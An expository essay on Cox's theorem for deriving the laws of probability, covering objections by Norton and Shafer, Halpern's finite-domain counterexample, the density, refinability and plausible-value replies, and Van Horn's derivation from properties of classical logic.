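Holik, Plastino and Sáenz (2018), in *Natural information measures in Cox' approach for contextual probabilistic theories*, describe how Cox's method carries over to quantum theory. Statements about any single experiment, such as a measurement along one direction, still follow classical logic, and their probabilities obey the usual rules. A quantum state gives a classical distribution for each experiment, but no single classical distribution covers all of them. In earlier work, the three physicists extended Cox's argument to the statements about all experiments taken together and obtained the quantum rules. Under these rules, not-A still has probability 1 − P(A),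 but probabilities add only for results that are perpendicular to each other.

Grillo (2026), in *The universal logic of repeated experiments*, constructs the corresponding structure for an experiment repeated any number of times, and proves that it is classical in this respect only if the original one was. Grillo plans to use it to study Cox's notion of reasonable expectation outside classical logic. This work supports both Cox's method, because consistency with a logic severely restricts plausibilities, and Colyvan's objection, because the restrictions depend on the logic.

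### Does the axiom prejudge what plausibility is?

Norton's most general complaint is that the inventors of proofs like Cox's work backwards. They start with the laws of probability they want to derive, look for premises that yield them, and find those premises natural because they already believe the conclusion. In a passage that Caticha quotes, Norton calls the dependence of belief in not-A on belief in A "alien and arbitrary" for anyone who has not prejudged what belief must be.

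The charge of working backwards is weak on its own, because any valid argument has premises strong enough for its conclusion, and how someone found them does not affect whether they are true. But Norton also points out that the negation axiom assumes a scale of support running from complete belief down to complete disbelief, when the minimum could instead mean complete ignorance. If the minimum means disbelief, the lowest value for A goes with the highest value for not-A, and it is natural for each value to determine the other across the whole scale. If it means ignorance, a low value for A implies nothing about not-A. Cox's remark about conflicting arguments fits the scale that ends in disbelief, but he gives no argument against the one that ends in ignorance.

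Norton has a similar objection to the conjunction axiom. Suppose someone grades probabilities only as "low" (below 1/2) or "high" (above 1/2), setting aside certainty and impossibility. Two inputs of 0.9 are both high, and so is their product, 0.81. Two inputs of 0.6 are also both high, but their product, 0.36, is low. The grades of the inputs therefore do not determine the grade of the conjunction. Caticha holds that a few categories are too crude for a theory meant to apply to every subject. This is reasonable for someone designing such a theory, but it makes Cox's axioms design requirements rather than facts about every sensible way of grading plausibility.

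Caticha tries to answer the complaint about negation without assuming f. He starts from "or" and assumes that the plausibility of "A or B" given X depends on four values: those of A and of B given X, and those of each given X and the other. If A and B exclude each other, the last two both equal the value of impossibility, which leaves a function of two inputs. Because "A or (B or C)" is equivalent to "(A or B) or C", this function must satisfy the associativity equation, whose solution lets plausibilities be rescaled so that the values of exclusive statements add. Since A and not-A exclude each other and "A or not-A" is certain, their values must add up to the value of certainty, which proves the connection between them that Cox assumed.

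The new premise is no easier for Shafer to accept. In the witness example, "1 or 3" and "5" both have belief 0, and together they make up "odd", which has belief 0.6. "1 or 3" and "2" also have belief 0 each, but together they make up "below 4", which has belief 0. No function of the two separate beliefs can give both 0.6 and 0.

Norton had already shown why the two approaches must be accepted or rejected together. He starts from a general form of the negation axiom, in which the plausibilities of B and of "A and B" determine that of "not-A and B", and a larger value for B always gives a larger result. One can then invert the rule to get the plausibility of B from those of "A and B" and "not-A and B", which gives a rule for combining the plausibilities of exclusive statements. Caticha describes his own reply as partial. Van Horn's 2017 derivation departs further from Cox, since it assumes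 neither real numbers nor an axiom for negation.

Norton compares Cox-style proofs to the attempts to prove Euclid's parallel postulate, which ended with the discovery that other geometries are consistent. Euclid's geometry remained correct wherever its postulates hold, and Norton thinks the laws of probability are likewise correct wherever their premises hold. For the radium atom, physics gives a definite chance of decay, so low support for decay within 30 seconds means high support for survival, and the sum rule applies. For the unnamed element of 2100, Norton sees nothing in our evidence that would make the rule apply.

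## How many propositions the derivation needs

If there are too few propositions, plausibilities can satisfy both of Cox's axioms, combine by a smooth and strictly increasing F, and still be impossible to rescale into probabilities. Cox derived the associativity equation by grouping three propositions in two ways. This proves the equation only for values that some three propositions have, but the calculus that follows requires it to hold for all values.

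One roll of a fair die shows how large the gap is. Every plausibility is a ratio of two numbers of faces, so there are only 13 possible values, from 0, 1/6 and 1/5 up to 5/6 and 1, and not every combination of them occurs. Given "below 5", "below 3" has plausibility 1/2, and given "below 3", "1" has plausibility 1/2. A chain of three such halvings would have to start with eight faces, but the die has only six. If the only propositions are about this roll, Cox's argument therefore does not show that F(1/2, F(1/2, 1/2)) should equal F(F(1/2, 1/2), 1/2).

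### Twelve faces and a small change

Halpern used this gap to build a counterexample, which he published in a preliminary version in 1996 and in full in 1999. It has twelve possibilities, which we can picture as the faces of a heavily loaded twelve-sided die with these weights:

| Faces | Weights |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 3, 2, 6 |
| 4, 5, 6 | 5, 6, 8 (each × 10⁴) |
| 7, 8, 9 | 3, 8, 8 (each × 10⁸) |
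| 10, 11, 12 | 3, 2, 14 (each × 10¹⁸) |

Dividing weights by weights gives an ordinary probability function. Given "1 or 2", for example, "1" has probability 3/(3 + 2), or 3/5. Halpern then changes the weights only for conditions that leave 10, 11 and 12 all possible. For those conditions, the 3 in the last row becomes 3 − δ and the 2 becomes 2 + δ, where δ is a tiny positive number. Someone with these opinions thinks 10 is slightly less plausible relative to 11 when 12 is still possible than when 12 has been ruled out.

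Halpern reverses the order of F's inputs used so far, putting B|(A and X) before A|X. Each row below fixes one value of F. In the top row, "1" is the same claim as "1 and (1 or 2)", so F(3/5, 5/11) must be 3/11.

| Query | Wider claim | Condition | Query given wider claim | Wider claim given condition | Query given condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "1" | "1 or 2" | "1, 2 or 3" | 3/5 | 5/11 | 3/11 |
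| "4" | "4 or 5" | "4, 5 or 6" | 5/11 | 11/19 | 5/19 |
| "7" | "7 or 8" | "7, 8 or 9" | 3/11 | 11/19 | 3/19 |
| "10" | "10 or 11" | "10, 11 or 12" | 3/5 | 5/19 | (3 − δ)/19 |

Now put the values 3/5, 5/11 and 11/19 into the two sides of the associativity equation:

F(3/5, F(5/11, 11/19)) = F(3/5, 5/19) = (3 − δ)/19

F(F(3/5, 5/11), 11/19) = F(3/11, 11/19) = 3/19

The results differ, so F is not associative. The person is still not contradicting themselves, because no three propositions about this die have the values 3/5, 5/11 and 11/19 in a single chain. The value 5/11 follows 3/5 in a chain among the faces 1 to 3 and precedes 11/19 in a separate one among the faces 4 to 6.

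Rescaling doesn't help. If a rescaling P obeyed the product rule, the four rows of the table would give

P(3/19) = P(3/11) · P(11/19) = P(3/5) · P(5/11) · P(11/19)

P((3 − δ)/19) = P(3/5) · P(5/19) = P(3/5) · P(5/11) · P(11/19)

Two different plausibilities would then have the same rescaled value, which is impossible for an order-preserving function.

The large powers of ten give the four groups of faces very different weights. If a condition includes faces from several groups, the heaviest group has nearly all the weight, so every probability is within 0.002 of its value for that group alone. This lets Halpern check that the same two inputs never lead to different outputs. He also makes δ too small to reverse any ranking, which is possible because a finite domain has finitely many probabilities and so a smallest nonzero gap between them.

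The example meets almost every condition used to derive the two rules. All values lie between 0 and 1, the values of A and not-A add up to 1, and so do those of exclusive alternatives that cover every case. F is symmetric, strictly increasing above 0 and infinitely differentiable, with F(x,1) = x and F(x,0) = 0. Requiring smoothness excluded the weakest-link rule, but it cannot exclude this function, because we can draw a smooth increasing surface through any finite set of points that are themselves in increasing order. Halpern's F can be ordinary multiplication with a slight dent near (3/5, 5/19).

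The example's departure from probability can be made as small as we like. Halpern conjectures that every function satisfying Cox's assumptions is close to a rescaled probability, though he leaves "close" undefined. If he is right, the example would make little difference to calculations, but it still refutes the claim that these assumptions allow only probability.

### Why finite domains mattered

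Halpern is a computer scientist, and researchers in artificial intelligence had been relying on Cox's theorem. Horvitz, Heckerman and Langlotz used it in 1986 to compare probability with rival methods, and in 1988 Peter Cheeseman called it the strongest argument for using standard probability. Halpern thought the domains of most interest in such work were finite. For example, a program that diagnoses faults from a fixed list considers only finitely many propositions. Halpern's counterexample also applies to the versions of the theorem by Heckerman and his colleagues, which require F to be continuous and strictly increasing instead of differentiable.

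Similar gaps appear in other proofs. Reichenbach assumed that the plausibilities of exclusive statements add, and derived the equation F(x,z) + F(y,z) = F(x + y, z). F must be multiplication if this equation holds for all values, but the argument establishes the equation only for values that actual exclusive statements take. The example with twelve faces also refutes part of a theorem in Terrence Fine's 1973 book, which started from comparisons of plausibility and claimed that F must be associative. The psychologist Jean-Claude Falmagne had reported the same kind of mistake in 1981, in a model of choice, and knew of at least two more in psychology.

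### The premises in full

The mathematician Jeff Paris noticed the problem before Halpern. In *The Uncertain Reasoner's Companion* (1994), Paris gave a rigorous proof of Cox's theorem with an extra premise that fills the gap. Van Horn summarizes a modern version of the theorem in five premises:

- C1. Every plausibility A|X is a real number.
- C2. Equivalent queries have the same plausibility on the same condition, and no query is more plausible than a tautology.
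- C3. Some function that never increases turns the plausibility of A into that of not-A.
- C4. The triples of values A|X, B|(A and X) and C|(A and B and X) come arbitrarily close to every point of the unit cube.
- C5. Some continuous function F, strictly increasing above the lowest plausibility, gives the plausibility of "A and B" from those of A given X and of B given "A and X".

C4 is Paris's density assumption. For any three numbers between 0 and 1, such as 0.5, 0.71 and 0.3, and any margin of error, there must be a condition and three propositions whose plausibilities are within that margin of the numbers. The grouping argument proves the associativity equation for these propositions, and because F is continuous, the equation then holds for all values in between. Paris also used density to extend the equations for negation, which have the same gap.

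Shafer rejects C1, C3 and C5, and Colyvan rejects C2 because it includes the law of excluded middle. Halpern largely accepts these four if we grant that plausibilities are numbers, but he does not find C4 natural. No finite domain can satisfy C4, because finitely many propositions have only finitely many plausibilities. Paris himself did not find C4 very appealing.

### Assuming the equation for all values

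In the first published reply, *On the Correctness and Reasonableness of Cox's Theorem for Finite Domains*, Snow (1998) defended Cox by pointing out that Cox had made the assumption that rules out the counterexample. In a mailing-list message, *Cox's Theorem*, Snow (1999) located the assumption just after equation 8 of the 1946 article, where Cox takes the associativity equation to hold for all values. Halpern conceded the point in his answer, *Re: Cox's Theorem*, and said he was embarrassed to have missed it, but maintained that his results and their interpretation were unaffected.

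Both were right. Cox's conclusion follows from what he assumed in 1946, so the theorem was never false. But assuming the equation for all values comes close to assuming the product rule, because the rest of that rule's derivation is calculus that works regardless of what the inputs of F represent. Halpern therefore thought Snow's correction made the theorem harder to accept.

Halpern's follow-up paper does prove a version of the theorem on these terms. It keeps Paris's other premises but replaces density with the assumption that the associativity equation and Cox's two equations for negation hold for every value between 0 and 1. This version has the advantage of applying to finite domains, including the twelve-sided die, whose owner now violates a premise. But if no proposition about the die has plausibility 0.71, it is hard to see how good reasoning about the die could require anything of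 F at 0.71. The only reason given for the new premise is that the equations hold for the values that do occur.

Snow (1999), in *counterexample to cox*, explained why the assumption is missing from Cox's last paper on the subject, published in 1978. By then Cox treated the rules as relationships among variables and explicitly stated the range and density of the values that plausibility could take, so he did not need a separate assumption. The omission was therefore not careless, but the derivation still depends on density. Snow also granted that anyone who denies a premise may deny the conclusion.

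Nir Friedman suggested to Halpern that the derivation might also work within a single finite domain under the premise that essentially no two plausibilities are equal. Nobody had proved that this premise was enough when Halpern reported the suggestion, and it would exclude a fair die, whose faces are equally plausible.

### One function for every subject

Van Horn argues that the counterexample depends on the mistaken idea that each domain has its own plausibility function. Logic has a single consequence relation, which we apply to dice and testimony alike by stating everything relevant about the subject in the premises. Van Horn thinks plausibility should work the same way, with one function covering every subject and the condition containing all the background information. The values that arise for one die are then only a small sample of the function's values, so they don't need to be dense.

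However, Halpern had considered this option in the paper that contains the counterexample, and called it perhaps the most reasonable way to recover the theorem. In the follow-up, he proved that the theorem holds for one function on many domains if F and the rule for negation are the same in all of them and the domains together satisfy density. Each domain can be finite, but there must be infinitely many of them. Halpern also thought this was in the spirit of Cox and of Jaynes, who began every problem with a finite set and allowed infinite sets only as limits of finite ones. The two sides agree on the mathematics but disagree on whether having a single function is part of what plausible reasoning means or a further premise that needs defending.

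I think the assumption that one F covers every subject is a further premise, because Venn doubted whether one set of laws could. If we assume it from the start, the theorem establishes what the common law must be, but not that there is one. We can't safely avoid the premise by applying Cox's argument within each subject separately, because Halpern's example shows that the argument can fail if the subject is small.

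A single function must also take enough values, a separate requirement that Van Horn's 2003 guide to the theorem calls "universality". He argues that a general logic of plausible reasoning should at least be able to handle three unrelated propositions with more or less any plausibilities. The logic may skip some numbers, for example by using only fractions, but it should not exclude a whole interval of values.

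Van Horn adds that even a small domain can produce infinitely many degrees of plausibility, because we may have different background information about it. For example, we might know only that a point lies somewhere on the edge of a right triangle with a certain width and height. The plausibility that it lies on the vertical side should rise smoothly as the triangle gets taller, although the proposition stays the same. This example gives infinitely many values, but they are not dense between 0 and 1. If plausibility follows length, the value stays below 1/2, because the sloping side is always longer than the vertical one. A better example is whether a radioactive atom will decay within a minute, which can have any plausibility between 0 and 1 depending on the half-life we measure. Snow had used objective probabilities in the same way. We can adopt such a value even if we can't feel the difference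 between it and a slightly higher or lower one.

These examples treat background information as separate from the propositions in the domain, whereas Halpern, like Cox, conditions on propositions. The example of an atom's half-life will not persuade someone who accepts only the twelve faces and their combinations as conditions, though it is hard to think of a real reasoner who would be that strict.

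Halpern objects that all these versions of the theorem exclude a notion of belief with only finitely many grades, such as "impossible", "unlikely", "even", "likely" and "certain". Van Horn replies that Halpern gives no reason to want one. A stronger reply is that strict increase already rules out finite scales if it holds for bank statements of any length. Each further doubtful entry in Cox's bank statement makes it less plausible that all the entries are correct, so there is no limit to the number of grades needed. Density requires more than an infinite scale, but Halpern's objection applies to strict increase as well.

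### Adding propositions to a domain

We can also start with one finite domain and enlarge it. Another theorem in Halpern's follow-up assumes that we can add irrelevant propositions, such as the results of coin tosses, until density holds. Savage made a similar assumption in his theory of preference. The drawback of enlarging the domain, as Halpern notes, is that we must have opinions about events that never interested us, and these opinions must satisfy all the other premises.

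Arnborg and Sjödin (2015) assume much less in *What is the plausibility of probability?*. Their refinability assumption says that if a proposition already has plausibility *p* on some condition, we can introduce a new proposition with plausibility *p* given any possible proposition we choose, without changing the existing plausibilities. We must also be able to make two new propositions independent of each other, or mutually exclusive if their values allow it. No new value has to be available at the outset. The reasoning is that whatever led us to judge one thing plausible to degree *p* could lead us to judge something else equally plausible.

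A single refinement is enough to expose Halpern's function. Suppose we add a spinner that lands on red with plausibility 3/5 given "4". The value 3/5 is already in use, since "1" has it given "1 or 2". Now take "4, 5 or 6" as the condition and work out the plausibility of "4 and red" in two ways:

- "4" has plausibility 5/19, and "red" given "4" has 3/5. The result is F(3/5, 5/19), which faces 10 to 12 have fixed at (3 − δ)/19.
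- Given "4 or 5", "4" has plausibility 5/11, so "4 and red" has F(3/5, 5/11), or 3/11. "4 or 5" itself has plausibility 11/19. The result is F(3/11, 11/19), which faces 7 to 9 have fixed at 3/19.

The same statement now has two plausibilities. Halpern's reasoner avoids a contradiction only by never thinking about the spinner. Arnborg and Sjödin hold that if an ordinary addition like this makes a model inconsistent, we should reject the model. This seems to me the most persuasive reply to the counterexample, because it shows a problem with the twelve-faced die example itself without requiring infinitely many propositions in advance.

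Arnborg and Sjödin proved that, for domains with finitely many plausibility values, refinability and strictly monotone rules for "and", "not" and exclusive "or" are enough to imply that the plausibilities are a rescaled probability. Defenders of belief functions would still reject the rules for "not" and "or", as they rejected Cox's.

The result fails in infinite domains. The two authors found refinable systems with infinitely many values, all of them real numbers, that no rescaling turns into ordinary probabilities. They could have excluded these systems by adding a premise such as the Archimedean assumption, which says that if we add any nonzero plausibility to itself often enough, the total exceeds the plausibility of the denial. They weakened the conclusion instead. If the functions for "and" and "not" are defined for all the plausibilities in the system, the values fit into a number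 system where the product and sum rules hold, but that number system may contain infinitesimals, which are positive numbers smaller than all of the fractions 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on.

Arnborg and Sjödin think that people who use plausibilities only to calculate expected utilities have no compelling reason to accept the premises that exclude infinitesimals, except perhaps the direct assumption that plausibilities are real numbers. For these people, two options that differ by an infinitesimal are practically equal. Arnborg and Sjödin also note that every finite system with infinitesimals is equivalent to one with ordinary probabilities. Allowing infinitesimals therefore matters only for infinite domains, where Cox's theorem would no longer single out the standard theory.

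### Quantities as well as propositions

Dupré and Tipler (2009), in *New Axioms for Rigorous Bayesian Probability*, avoid both density and continuity by applying plausibility to unknown quantities, such as a temperature or the payment on a ticket. They write *PV*(x|X) for the plausible value of a quantity x given X. A proposition counts as a quantity that is 1 if the proposition is true and 0 if it is false, so x · B equals x if B is true and 0 otherwise. Besides an axiom that describes the algebra of quantities and one about sums of quantities, which the two rules do not need, they assume:

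- Rescaling: *PV*(ax + b|X) = a · *PV*(x|X) + b, for any numbers a and b.
- Order: if X implies that x is at most y, then *PV*(x|X) is at most *PV*(y|X).
- Cox's axiom for quantities: for any fixed B and X, the value *PV*(x|B and X) determines *PV*(x · B|X).

The sum rule follows directly from the rescaling axiom. Not-A, treated as a quantity, is 1 − A, so the axiom gives it the value 1 − *PV*(A|X).

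The product rule takes a few lines. By Cox's axiom for quantities, there is some function h, which may depend on B and X, such that

*PV*(x · B|X) = h(*PV*(x|B and X))

for every quantity x. To find h, let x be a known number r. Its plausible value is r on any condition, and the rescaling axiom gives r · B the value r · *PV*(B|X). So h(r) = r · *PV*(B|X) for every number r. If we now let x be a proposition A, we get

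*PV*(A and B|X) = *PV*(A|B and X) · *PV*(B|X)

For example, one ticket on a fair die pays $6 if the roll is odd, and another pays $9 if the roll is odd and below 4. Given that the roll is odd, the second ticket has a plausible value of $9 × 2/3 = $6, the same as the first. Cox's axiom for quantities therefore requires the tickets to have equal values before the roll too. The first is worth $6 × 1/2 = $3, so the second must also be worth $3, and "odd and below 4" has plausibility 3/9, or 1/3.

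Halpern's function fails this test. Given "10 or 11", a ticket that pays $1 on a 10 is worth the same as a guaranteed 60 cents. Given "10, 11 or 12", a ticket that pays 60 cents on "10 or 11" is worth 0.6 × 5/19, or 3/19 of a dollar, while the $1 ticket on 10 is worth only (3 − δ)/19.

Dupré and Tipler, in *The Cox Theorem, Unknowns and Plausible Value*, object to continuity because we build propositions from finitely many symbols, so propositions resemble whole numbers more than points on a line. Their own proof gets its infinite supply of values from the real numbers, since it determines h by trying every real number r as a known quantity. Because the domain contains all the real numbers, it can have very few propositions.

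Extending Cox's axiom to quantities also makes it stronger. Many people would give the median as their most plausible value for an unknown quantity, and medians satisfy the rescaling and order axioms. Suppose "odd" has probability 0.6, and a ticket pays $6 if the roll is odd. Its median payment before the roll is $6. A second ticket pays $0, $6 or $10 if the roll is odd, with probabilities 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. Given "odd", both tickets have a median of $6, but the second ticket's median before the roll is $0, because it pays nothing with probability 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.64. Someone who reports medians therefore violates Cox's axiom for quantities, and would need a reason to stop reporting them.

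The rescaling axiom is the most restrictive. Dupré and Tipler defend it as a matter of units, since a plausible height in centimeters should be 100 times the plausible height in meters. This is reasonable for heights, but applied to propositions, it amounts to assuming that the values of A and not-A add up to 1. Shafer's witness, who assigns belief 0 to both "below 4" and its denial, violates the axiom. Someone who reports the squares of probabilities also violates it, although Cox's theorem was meant to show that such a person is using probabilities on another scale.

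## Deriving the laws from properties of classical logic alone

Every version of Cox's argument described so far assumes some rule by which the plausibility of a compound statement depends on other plausibilities, but Van Horn's 2017 theorem does not. Of the premises C1 to C5, it keeps only a version of C2, the premise about equivalent statements. It therefore doesn't require the functions F and f, a density assumption, or plausibilities that are real numbers, and it allows pairs of plausibilities that we cannot compare.

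The theorem starts from logical consequence instead. A change that never affects what follows from X should not affect how plausible X makes anything. Van Horn compares the single function for all subjects to a computer program whose only information is its two input formulas, the query and the condition. The formulas use symbols from one infinite supply, and these symbols have no built-in meanings.

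### Four requirements

Each of the theorem's requirements carries over a property of logical consequence:

- R1. If X and Y are logically equivalent, and A and B are equivalent assuming X, then A|X = B|Y.
- R2. If the symbol s does not occur in A, X or E, then adding "s if and only if E" to the condition X does not change A|X.
- R3. If Y is not a contradiction and has no symbol in common with A or X, then adding Y to the condition X does not change A|X.
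- R4. If X implies "if A then B" but does not imply "if B then A", then A|X is strictly less than B|X.

R1 reflects the fact that rewording an argument's premises or conclusion does not affect whether the conclusion follows. A and B need to be equivalent only when we assume X, as "even" and "not odd" are for a die roll.

R2 is about abbreviations. Mathematicians often introduce a new symbol for a long expression during a proof, and this never lets them prove anything new about the old symbols. R3 is similar. Describing the weather in symbols of its own does not help us prove anything about a die.

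Someone might try to avoid both requirements by considering a subject with no spare symbols, as Halpern's reasoner with the twelve-faced die never considers a spinner. Van Horn replies that ordinary logic always lets us define a new term or combine two unrelated subjects, so forbidding either here would be artificial.

R4 relies on comparisons that logic already provides. If a die shows exactly one face, "1" implies "1 or 2", but not the other way round. "1 or 2" is true in every case where "1" is true, and in one more. Neither "1" nor "2" implies the other, so R4 does not apply to them. These comparisons depend on the condition. Once we learn that the die did not show a 2, "1" and "1 or 2" become equivalent, and R1 makes them equally plausible.

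### Reducing every condition to a list of cases

The proof first removes the subject matter from the query and the condition. Suppose the query is *a* and the condition is "*a* or *b*", and we know nothing else about *a* and *b*. Three truth assignments satisfy the condition, and we can name each of them with a new symbol:

- t₁ for "*a* and *b*"
- t₂ for "*a* and not *b*"
- t₃ for "*b* and not *a*"

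By R2, adding these definitions to the condition does not change the plausibility of *a*. The enlarged condition implies that *a* is true exactly when "t₁ or t₂" is true, so by R1 we can replace the query with "t₁ or t₂".

Next we turn the definitions around. Exactly the same truth assignments satisfy the enlarged condition and the following three statements together:

- Exactly one of t₁, t₂ and t₃ is true.
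- *a* if and only if (t₁ or t₂).
- *b* if and only if (t₁ or t₃).

R1 therefore lets us use these as the condition instead. The query no longer mentions *a* or *b*, and the condition mentions them only to define them, so by R2 we can delete both definitions. This leaves

*a*|(*a* or *b*) = (t₁ or t₂)|(exactly one of t₁, t₂, t₃)

The same steps work for any query and condition. If *n* truth assignments satisfy X, and A is true in *m* of them, then A|X is the plausibility that one of the first *m* of *n* propositions is true, given that exactly one of the *n* is true, so it can depend only on *m* and *n*.

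### From counts to fractions

So far, two cases out of three could still have a different plausibility from four out of six, but R3 makes them equal. Suppose we add to the condition the statement that a coin landed on exactly one of heads and tails. This is irrelevant to *a* and *b*, so the plausibility of *a* stays the same. But each of the three cases has now split into two, and *a* is true in four of the six. A statement with *k* alternatives cancels any common factor *k* in the same way, so A|X depends only on the fraction *m*/*n*.

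R1 and R2 alone would cancel only factors of 2, because an unused symbol doubles both counts. For example, let A|X be *m*/*n* raised to the power *q*, where *q* is the largest odd factor of *n*. This function satisfies R1, R2 and R4, but it gives one case out of two the value 1/2 and three cases out of six the value 1/8.

R4 then implies that different fractions correspond to different plausibilities. For example, 2/5 and 1/2 are 4/10 and 5/10. Given that exactly one of ten cases holds, "one of the first four" implies "one of the first five", but not conversely, so the former is strictly less plausible. The same argument works for any two fractions, because they have a common denominator. Plausibilities therefore have the same order as the fractions, so any two of them can be compared. R4 did not assume this comparability, which Keynes and Norton denied.

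If we rescale each plausibility to its fraction, the result is

P(A given X) = (number of truth assignments satisfying A and X) / (number satisfying X)

The probability of *a* given "*a* or *b*" is 2/3. If the condition is "if *a* then *b*" instead, there are three possible cases: both are true, only *b* is true, or neither is true. The probability of *a* is then 1/3.

The product rule now follows by counting. Let *n* truth assignments satisfy X, let *p* of these also satisfy B, and let *m* of those *p* also satisfy A. Then

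P(A and B given X) = *m*/*n* = *p*/*n* × *m*/*p* = P(B given X) × P(A given B and X)

This assumes that *p* is not 0. When *p* is 0, the rule becomes 0 = 0 × 1, because Van Horn adopts the convention that every statement has probability 1 on a contradictory condition. The sum rule holds for any condition X that is not contradictory, because each truth assignment that satisfies X satisfies exactly one of A and not-A.

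This proof finds the values first, whereas Cox derived the laws and left most of the values open. The formula is essentially Laplace's definition of probability as the ratio of favorable cases to possible cases. Laplace required the cases to be equally possible, which looks circular because "equally possible" seems to mean "equally probable". Van Horn can drop this requirement because a possible case is just a truth assignment that satisfies the condition.

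The theorem would be empty if no function could meet all four requirements, so Van Horn also checks that the ratio does:

- Equivalent statements have the same counts, or counts that differ by a common factor if one mentions extra symbols, so R1 holds.
- Each truth assignment that satisfies X extends to a newly defined symbol in exactly one way, so R2 holds.
- An irrelevant statement multiplies both counts by the same number, so R3 holds.
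- If B is true in all of A's cases and at least one other, B has the higher count, so R4 holds.

This check has to be separate from the main proof, which only establishes what the function must be if there is one.

### Bertrand's boxes

Counting truth assignments requires care about what the condition contains. Van Horn illustrates this with a puzzle of Joseph Bertrand's. Three identical boxes stand in a row, each with two drawers and a coin in each drawer. One box has two gold coins, one has two silver coins, and one has a coin of each kind. You open the first drawer of the second box and find gold. What is the probability that the other drawer also contains gold?

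If we consider only the second box, there are two cases, since the other coin is either gold or silver, and the probability seems to be 1/2. But we also know that there is one box of each kind. The truth assignments have to cover all six drawers, and six of them are compatible with everything we know:

| Coins in the second box | The other two boxes | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Gold, gold | The mixed box and the silver box in either order, with gold in either drawer of the mixed box | 4 |
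| Gold, silver | The gold box and the silver box in either order | 2 |

The answer is therefore 4/6, or 2/3, which agrees with the usual solution by Bayes' theorem. We cannot use R3 to ignore the contents of the other boxes, even though they seem irrelevant, because the statement that there is one box of each kind also mentions the second box.

### The debt to Clayton and Waddington

The proof's strategy builds on a paper by Clayton and Waddington, who wanted to make the premises of Cox's theorem more intuitive. According to Van Horn, they proved density and the strict increase of F from other assumptions, without needing to solve any functional equations. In certain cases, called "N-urns", they also derived the classical ratio of favorable to possible cases.

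They made eleven assumptions. Under one of them, translation invariance, renaming the symbols consistently throughout the query and the condition leaves the plausibility unchanged. Van Horn replaced this with R2 and R3, showed that every query and condition reduces to one kind of N-urn, the "exactly one of *n*" used above, and could then drop C1 and six of their assumptions. This is a considerable gain, but a shorter list is not necessarily weaker, and R2 and R4 both turn out to be strong assumptions.

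### Why R4 has to be strict

Suppose A|X takes only three values: "false" if X rules A out, "true" if X implies A, and "unknown" otherwise. This function depends only on logical consequence, so it satisfies R1, R2 and R3. It violates R4, because "1" and "1 or 2" are both "unknown" before a die is rolled.

No finite number of grades is enough. Take *n* symbols and let the condition be that the first implies the second, the second implies the third, and so on. None of the reverse implications follows, so R4 requires *n* different plausibilities, and *n* can be as large as we like. R4 therefore excludes the five-grade scale from "impossible" to "certain" that Halpern wanted to allow.

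In the discussion under Van Horn's post *Bayesian probability theory as extended logic*, a reader asked why R4 uses "less than" instead of "at most". The reader pointed out that the strict version gives every logically possible world a nonzero probability, and called this a strong assumption. The reply was that X contains all the information we have, so if X does not rule a world out, we have no basis for giving it probability 0.

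That is a good reason not to treat an open possibility as impossible, but the three-valued function already meets that requirement by assigning "unknown" to every open possibility. The proof also needs the claim that two open possibilities together are more plausible than either one alone.

Defenders of belief functions have reason to deny this claim. If we have no evidence beyond X, Shafer's theory lets us assign all the support to the whole set of possible cases. Every statement that X neither implies nor rules out then has belief 0 and a maximum belief of 1. This pair of values corresponds to "unknown", so the three-valued function is equivalent to Shafer's representation of complete ignorance. R1, R2 and R3 allow this function, and only R4 excludes it.

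Shafer could say that before there is any evidence, nothing supports "1" and nothing supports "1 or 2", so neither has more support than the other. Norton, who argues in *Not Bayes* against treating the axioms of probability as universal rules of inference, could say the same. This position is coherent if plausibility measures only positive support. It is harder to maintain if plausibility is also meant to guide choices, because a bet on "1 or 2" wins whenever a bet on "1" does, and also wins on a 2.

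The same disagreement underlies an exchange on the web page *probability theory does not extend logic*. A commenter objected to representing credibility by a single number and suggested intuitionistic logic as a test case. Van Horn replied that the newer theorem derives the single number from properties of classical logic instead of assuming it. His reply is correct but does not address the commenter's example, because the theorem does not cover intuitionistic logic. Among the properties of classical logic, the ordering in R4 is the one that excludes pairs of numbers as a measure of ignorance.

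### Does R2 bring in the principle of indifference?

The principle of indifference makes alternatives equally probable when nothing favors any of them. Carnap distrusted it, as others had before him. Swanson recounts that the principle goes back to Laplace, and that Keynes warned immediately after stating it that it "may lead to paradoxical and even contradictory conclusions". None of the four requirements mentions equal probabilities, but surprisingly, R1 and R2 are enough to give every atomic statement the same plausibility as its denial when we know nothing.

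The derivation starts with the query *s* and a tautology as the condition. We define *t* as "not *s*". Given this definition, *s* is equivalent to "not *t*", so we can replace the query with "not *t*". The definition also serves as a definition of *s*, and since nothing else now mentions *s*, R2 lets us delete the definition. Hence *s* is as plausible as "not *t*", given no information. The same method lets us rename *t* to *s*, so *s* and "not *s*" are equally plausible, and by the sum rule each has probability 1/2.

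Van Horn acknowledges that this is an instance of the old principle. More generally, if swapping two symbols turns the condition into an equivalent one, the two symbols must be equally plausible, even if both could be true together.

R2 therefore excludes some functions that obey the laws of probability. Suppose someone gives every symbol probability 0.7, independently of the others, and calculates everything else by the product and sum rules. Now add the definition of *t* as "not *s*". There are two possible cases:

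- *s* is true and *t* is false, with weight 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21.
- *s* is false and *t* is true, with weight 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21.

The weights are equal, so *s* drops from 0.7 to 1/2 just because we introduced an abbreviation, in violation of R2.

This person can reply that they already had an opinion about *t*, so learning that *t* is true exactly when *s* is false gave them new information. If *t* had been only a name for "not *s*", they would have given it probability 0.3 from the start and left *s* at 0.7, so in this sense their definitions change nothing either. R2 is more demanding because it treats a definition as one more formula in the condition, and because the plausibility function already covers every symbol before we define it. The fact that abbreviations are harmless implies R2 only if we also accept a single function for all subjects, whose symbols have no meanings of their own.

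If we accept this, indifference is hard to avoid. Van Horn asks what other option would be reasonable, since all we know from X is that one of its truth assignments is correct. A value of 0.7 for a meaningless symbol would have to come from somewhere other than X. But many people who use probability do not think that the information must determine the values. In *Axioms for the Measure of Evidence*, Fiorillo, Choi and Gómez-Ramírez (2025) defend indifference but believe that most Bayesians are "subjectivists", who think two people with the same information may reasonably assign different probabilities. Subjectivists can accept Cox's conclusion but have to reject R2.

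Fiorillo and colleagues also offer a more direct argument for equal probabilities. They say that a number measures the size of a set, and that counting treats all members of a set equally, so two mice and an elephant make three mammals. They conclude that any numerical measure of evidence must also rest on equal treatment. But we can also weigh the animals, and the elephant's weight is a much larger number than a mouse's. How we construct numbers does not settle whether the things we measure are equal. R2 is a better basis for indifference, because it at least shows what someone with unequal probabilities would have to give up.

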